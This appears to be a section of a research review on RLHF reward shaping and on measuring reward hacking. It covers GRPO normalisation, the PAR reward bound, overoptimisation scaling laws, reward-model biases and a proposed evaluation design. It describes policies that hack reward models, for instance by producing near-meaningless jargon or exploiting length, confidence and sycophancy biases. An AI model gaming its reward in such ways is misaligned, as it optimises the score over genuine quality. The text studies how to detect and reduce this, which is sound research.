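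The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. The table gives the advantages for four answers to one prompt.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
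| 0, 1, 2, 10 | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, 1.70 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |

The identical first two rows show that GRPO discards how clearly the reward model separates the answers to a prompt. This weakens the effect of strength-based margins, which widen the gaps on some prompts more than on others. It can also undo the benefit of penalising gaps between equally good answers, because when all four answers are equally good, GRPO scales up any tiny gaps that remain until they are as large as those on other prompts.

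The division preserves the relative gaps between scores within a prompt. In the third row, the second-best answer has a negative advantage because another answer scored 10. If a gap penalty reduced that score to 4, as in the last row, training would make the second-best answer more likely instead of less likely. The division also limits each answer's advantage, which cannot exceed 2 in a group of five, however high the score.

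| Change in the scores | Best of n | PPO, raw scores | PPO, whitened scores | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top two answers swap places | matters | matters | matters | matters |
| Every gap shrinks by the same factor | no effect | acts like a larger β | no effect | no effect |
| Gaps widen on some prompts only | no effect | matters | matters | no effect |
| The top answer moves further ahead of the rest | no effect | matters | matters | matters |

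Hong and colleagues' experiments used RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the spread of the scores, so shrinking the scores could still have acted like a larger β.

### Bounding the reward during policy training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and limit the reward when they train the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the score with

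σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer written by the starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. Subtracting r_ref matters because the plain loss leaves a free constant on each prompt, and this constant would otherwise decide which part of the curve the scores fall on. By default the method averages over ten references per prompt, but a single one worked about as well.

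In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with β = 0.005. The reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the final policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded their conversations out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench |
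|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Penalty on squared scores in the reward model's loss | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| Separate length and quality scores, using only quality | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Whitened scores | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Scores clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7% | 4.73 |
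| Scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When policies were trained on unshaped scores, the reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed. One reward-hacking policy answered a request for slides about chip design with a nearly meaningless string of technical and space-related words.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's preference probability, σ(r − r_ref), with the actual win rate according to the judge. The probability tracked the win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.39 above the reference. Above that, the relationship weakened, and a higher score was a poor sign of a better answer. PAR still rewards higher scores in that range, but less and less. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference answer's score, 0.16 at 1.39 points above it and 0.02 at 4 points above it.

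The table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the curve, because the methods also differ in scale. Whitening and rescaling to between 0 and 1 are both linear, yet the policy trained on whitened scores won 0.03% of comparisons and the one trained on rescaled scores won 67.0%. Whitened scores have a standard deviation of 1, whereas rescaled scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. At a fixed β, the rescaled scores act like raw scores with a larger KL penalty, which may explain much of the difference. In a separate test with unshaped scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward and improved the win rate.

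PAR benefits in the same way, because its slope never exceeds 0.25, so it shrinks every gap at least fourfold. After one pass over the data, it led linear rescaling by only 3.8 points. PAR's curve seems to matter more in longer training, since the linear method's win rate fell during a second pass while PAR's stayed high. Clipping also bounds the reward, but it may have failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean as the policy's scores increase.

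Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with unshaped scores on four base models, using about 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, unshaped scores led to reward hacking in both Gemma models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Gemma model's win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented the collapse in all three. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward.

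The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores, and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3 did slightly better without PAR, ending at 84% rather than 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps by stabilising the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict rewards and GRPO doesn't use. The benefit may also be smaller because GRPO limits each answer's advantage. The Llama result shows that reward hacking can occur even when the overall scale of the scores has no influence.

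The judge, GPT-5-nano, appears reasonably reliable here. Two of the researchers labelled 200 comparisons from a PAR run and gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with it on only about three-quarters of the comparisons. The researchers also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer has more time to stop training.

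### Does the reward model need a bound as well?

A penalty in the reward model's loss is a weak substitute for a bound on the reward. The penalty directly constrains only the scores of answers in the training pairs, so the policy can find an unusual answer that scores far above anything in the data. PAR limits the reward for every answer.

The policy trained with the squared-score penalty won no comparisons, which fits this explanation. But the penalty was weak. Its coefficient of 0.005 allows a gap of about 4.5 on a unanimous pair, and a single pass over the data may not produce a gap that large. A larger coefficient might have done better, but Fu and colleagues did not report results for stronger penalties.

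A gap penalty is less useful if the developer already uses PAR, though it might still help by putting the scores on a scale that suits PAR's curve. If two answers score 1 and 2 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards of 0.73 and 0.88. If all scores were ten times as large, the rewards would differ by only 0.00005, and training would barely favour the better answer. A strong margin could cause the same problem by pushing scores towards the flat ends of the curve. But dividing the scores by a constant before applying the curve would fix either case without retraining the reward model.

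PAR cannot correct the order in which a reward model ranks answers. If the model scores a padded answer above a concise one, it still does so after the transformation, given the same reference. Tie training and other methods that change which features affect the scores could therefore complement PAR. Fu and colleagues say that PAR can be combined with changes to the reward model, but they report no test of this.

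### When scores differ too little

Narrow gaps have a cost of their own. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy is likely to write. This variance is half the average squared gap between two sampled answers:

Var(r) = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

If the variance is low, no likely answer scores much above the average, so the gradient changes the policy little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). Shrinking every gap by a factor of 1,000 cuts the variance by a factor of a million, which makes this minimum time 100 times as long. The result holds for any measure of quality, including the gold reward, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

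To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ordered every pair as ArmoRM did but gave rewards with low variance. This perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall because of reward hacking.

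Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale before training, so their result doesn't count against every gap penalty. They created the low-variance model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on only half of the prompts, and the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. A coefficient that shrinks all gaps equally wouldn't cause this problem if the developer whitens the scores or adjusts β and the learning rate. GRPO's division should also restore most of the lost signal, though Razin and colleagues didn't test it with that reward model.

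The size of the effect in ordinary reward models is less certain. In the main experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, but this came from only a few reward models. In four variations with a smaller policy, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41.

A wide spread of scores also makes the policy learn a reward model's mistakes faster. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy with each of four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance (0.549). Training with it raised its own score the most (by 0.474) but gold reward the least (by 0.108). The model with the lowest variance (0.405) raised gold reward the most (by 0.176). It was also more accurate than RM-Gemma-2B on the policy's own answers (70.0% versus 63.9%).

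PAR mostly avoids the conflict between bounding the reward and keeping a useful spread, because its curve is steepest near the reference score, where the policy's answers score at the start of training. An answer that scores 0.5 above the reference and one that scores 0.5 below it get rewards that differ by 0.24. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve with the same bounds that stays almost flat until a score is well above the reference. It would give the same two answers rewards that differ by only 0.0005. The policy trained on it improved slowly at first and later hacked the reward anyway.

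## How would one show that a coefficient reduces reward hacking?

Most of the evidence for strength and disparity coefficients is accuracy on held-out pairs, whose answers usually come from ordinary language models. But reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whichever answers score highest, including any that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Suppose again that one reply in 10,000 uses a trick that the reward model overrates. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 replies, so there is only an 18% chance that the trick appears in it. If it appears once and the reward model gets that pair wrong, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. If the reward model instead picks the best of n replies, and a reply with the trick always wins, the winning reply uses the trick on 4% of prompts at n = 400 and on 63% at n = 10,000.

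### How well accuracy predicts the policy

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much gold reward its policies gain. They trained four language models of one to three billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and gold reward gained stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the prompts used in training. With only 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, but a strong relationship would probably have shown up for at least one of the four language models.

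This is partly because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the policy's average score on the egg prompt is 1.0. If a good answer scores 0.3 and a bad one 0.6, the reward model has ranked them wrongly, but training discourages both because they score below the average. If they score 1.2 and 1.5, the error is the same size, but training encourages both answers, and the bad one more strongly. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as wrong only when the rejected answer scores at least as high as both the chosen answer and the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gold reward better, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

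Some reward errors help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy was more likely to give the mediocre answer at the start, so it settled on that answer and stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. A coefficient could therefore lower the reward model's accuracy and still produce a better policy, as adaptive scaling did on the simulated robot Hopper.

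Accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only has to choose among a few samples. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the answers picked. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. *RewardBench 2* reports the best checkpoint for each reward model, which would hide any later decline from reward hacking. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, whatever its benchmark score, so a test of a coefficient should keep the base model fixed.

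Accuracy is also a weak predictor of policy performance for reward models that write out a judgement instead of only giving a score. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations between the two of 0.366, 0.382 and 0.220 on three benchmarks. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found a weak positive correlation and noted that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to different policies.

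The reward models in the first two studies differed in base model and training data, so accuracy might be more informative when comparing reward models that differ only in a coefficient. But most coefficients raise accuracy by only a point or two, and none of these results suggests that such a small gain reliably leads to a better policy.

### The gold-reward design

Having people rate a policy's answers throughout training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting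 point. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The fitted coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the KL penalty.) Roughly, a sets how quickly gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its highest gold reward, 1.79, at a KL of 20. By a KL of 148, the policy is no better than when it started.

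Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if longer answers were always better in those pairs, the policy may write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew. One pass over four times as many pairs gave substantially more gold reward than one pass over the original pairs, but four passes over the original pairs gave no more.

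In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved, but the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same, so the penalty acted like early stopping. A coefficient that only acts like a larger β should therefore also leave the gold reward at a given KL unchanged. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so runs can be fairly compared by KL only if they use the same method.

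The design can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the small model, or differences between the gold model's labels and what people want.

### What later work changed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same design to test ensembles. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward, and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL, but it did not reduce the decline and may have made it worse. Removing one known bias is therefore not enough to show that a method reduces reward hacking.

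Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a share p of those suit any given prompt. The most that the data can support is picking the best of about 2pM answers. Separately, a policy that moves a KL of only K from its start can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

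gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 50,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data limit is 3.7σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √log M, including when random noise had changed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

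Their proof of the upper limit holds however one fits the reward model, and would hold even if annotators reported the exact quality of both answers instead of just choosing one. In this theoretical model, neither a gap penalty nor a strength rating can raise the limit, though either might help a reward model get closer to it. Real reward models also generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the theoretical model mostly leaves out, and a coefficient could plausibly improve that generalisation.

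### Biases that persist in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) audited five reward models, four at or near the top of a current benchmark and one older. To test for length bias, it compared wrong answers to school maths problems with two kinds of correct answer, a concise one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. The older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones favoured concise ones and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, and seem to have overcorrected.

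All five models also preferred confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had got right without one. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the difference between the internal representations of, say, hedged and direct answers, which gives a direction p of length 1. They then removed the part of each answer's representation h that lies along p. If the last layer computes the score as v · h + b, the new score is

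v · h + b − (p · h)(v · p)

so the last layer no longer responds to that direction, and the rest of the score stays as it was. This reduced the biases towards length, confidence and the order of answers, and cost less than one point of average accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not fix sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

A disparity coefficient can't make that kind of targeted change. A strength coefficient could worsen the bias towards confidence if annotators tend to rate confident answers as "much better". The audit found faults that a policy could exploit, but it did not train policies to test whether they would.

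Baldo and colleagues trained policies and found that retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered only led the policy to different ones. A weakness of the experiment is that the new reward model may have inherited other errors from the original, because they chose the better answer in each new pair from replies that the original had scored in its top quarter.

Dynalize, a proposed remedy for reward hacking, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. If it finds one, it writes a penalty, and a second language model subtracts 0.5 from the score of any later reply that shows the habit. The counselling policy finished with a MindEval score of 3.80, against 3.37 without the penalties. Its score from the reward model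 was lower, at 0.92 rather than 1.00. The final policy's replies showed fewer than two of the discovered habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties.

The new pairs and the Dynalize penalties both add information about particular faults. A coefficient that leaves the preference data unchanged adds none beyond any strength ratings it uses, so it would be surprising if it removed a fault entirely. It could still make every fault less rewarding, including faults that nobody has noticed. That may be how sum-to-zero regularisation kept the gold reward rising, whereas the results for tied pairs depended on extra data. But a larger β also makes every fault less rewarding. To reduce reward hacking in a way that β can't, a coefficient has to shrink the reward for faults more than the reward for quality.

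### An experiment that could settle it

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template. It tests reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. The researchers had a gold model relabel a summarisation dataset, trained policies with many values of β, and plotted gold reward against KL. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the one that a penalty of β/i would give, but no value of β matched the resets for a one-billion-parameter policy, whose win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The method can therefore detect a change that retuning β does not reproduce. The resets gave no gain for one of the four policies tested, so a test of coefficients should also use more than one policy.

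For the coefficients, every reward model would start from the same base model and train on the same pairs. A first sweep could use these losses:

| Loss | Settings |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | no coefficient |
| Strength margin | margins of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, or of 1, 2 and 3 |
| Strength weight | weights of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 3 and 10 |
| Disparity penalty | λ = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Shuffled strengths | one margin and one weight, with the ratings assigned to pairs at random |

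Training each of the ten settings with five random seeds gives 50 reward models. The shuffled ratings are a control. If they help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from changing the size of the gradients, not from preference strength. A later round could combine the best margin or weight with the best λ.

The gold model could supply the strength ratings as well as the labels, but its ratings would contain unrealistically little noise, which would favour the strength coefficients. The researchers should add noise until two simulated annotators agree only about as well as Nvidia's annotators did before cleaning, when their weighted kappa was 0.489. They should also repeat the main comparison on pairs that people have rated.

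The cheapest test needs no policy training. The researchers sample several thousand answers to each prompt, score them once with the gold model, and have all 50 reward models pick the best of n. The KL from the starting policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.0 at n = 400 for every reward model, so the comparison is at matched KL automatically. The scale of the scores has no effect either, so any gain in gold reward must come from a better ordering of the answers. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their adaptive margin, with answers from policies of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

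One can also use the same samples to test whether the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/β) approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, as in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues. A coefficient that only rescales the scores doesn't change the curve of gold reward against KL. With 8,192 answers per prompt, this method can't reach a KL above 9, and it becomes unreliable well before that.

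Testing larger departures from the starting policy requires training policies. Using the best setting of each of the five losses, with five seeds and five values of β, would take 125 runs per starting policy. The researchers should choose those settings on separate prompts, so that a lucky result in the first sweep doesn't inflate the final comparison. They should train well past the point where the plain loss's gold reward peaks, and save checkpoints to compare policies at the same KL. RLOO would suit the main runs because it keeps the spread of the scores. Repeating them with GRPO would show whether any benefit remains when that spread is normalized away.

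The reward models' accuracy on the policy's own answers is also worth tracking. Ackermann and colleagues measured the pair loss on such answers, using labels from the gold model. To compare coefficients with this loss, the researchers would first need to put all the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, dividing every score gap by three would cut the loss on a pair ranked wrongly by 3 points from 3.05 to 1.31, even though the ranking would still be wrong.

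Human annotators should then compare the final policies, because a gold model may share errors with the reward models. If they compare two policies' answers at the same KL, without knowing which policy produced which, about 800 judgements give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Differences between seeds would increase the number of judgements needed. A second gold model, from another family and trained on different data, would be a cheaper partial check.

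Tests for known biases should cover both the reward model and the policy. The tests by Fein and colleagues would show whether a coefficient changes a reward model's bias towards length, confidence or agreement with the user, and similar prompts would show whether the policy has learned the same bias. These tests can't find new biases, so a language model should also search the policies' answers for repeated patterns, as in Dynalize.

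### Telling a real reduction from slower optimisation

Suppose the plain loss follows the reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4. One coefficient leaves the curve alone but slows the policy down. Another lowers b to 0.35 and leaves the speed alone. After the same number of training steps, the results might look like this:

| Reward model | KL reached | Gold reward there | Gold reward at KL 20 | Gold reward at KL 60 |
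|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 60 | 1.40 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Coefficient that only slows training | 20 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Coefficient that reduces hacking | 60 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 2.20 |

Comparing the finished policies would make both coefficients look better than the plain loss. At matched KL, the first coefficient has no advantage, and the plain loss would have reached the same 1.79 with a larger β or an earlier stop. The second coefficient does better than the plain loss at both KL distances, and its peak is higher and comes later, at a KL of 41 instead of 20. If the plain loss's curve stays fixed as β changes, no choice of β would reproduce that result.

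A higher gold reward at matched KL could also come from a larger a. The policy would then be better at every distance, which is useful, but whether hacking has fallen shows mainly in the size of the later decline. Convincing evidence of a reduction would be a smaller decline at high KL that appears in most seeds, for more than one starting policy, and in human ratings too. If the gold reward improves but the human ratings don't, the coefficient has probably moved the policy towards errors that the gold model shares.

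The best-of-n results would help explain any reduction in reward hacking. If a coefficient improves them too, the reward model is ranking answers better, and the benefit should carry over to most training methods. If the coefficient helps only in policy training, the more likely cause is a change in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and a bound on the reward such as PAR might have the same effect without retraining the reward model. PAR with the plain reward model would therefore be a useful extra baseline.
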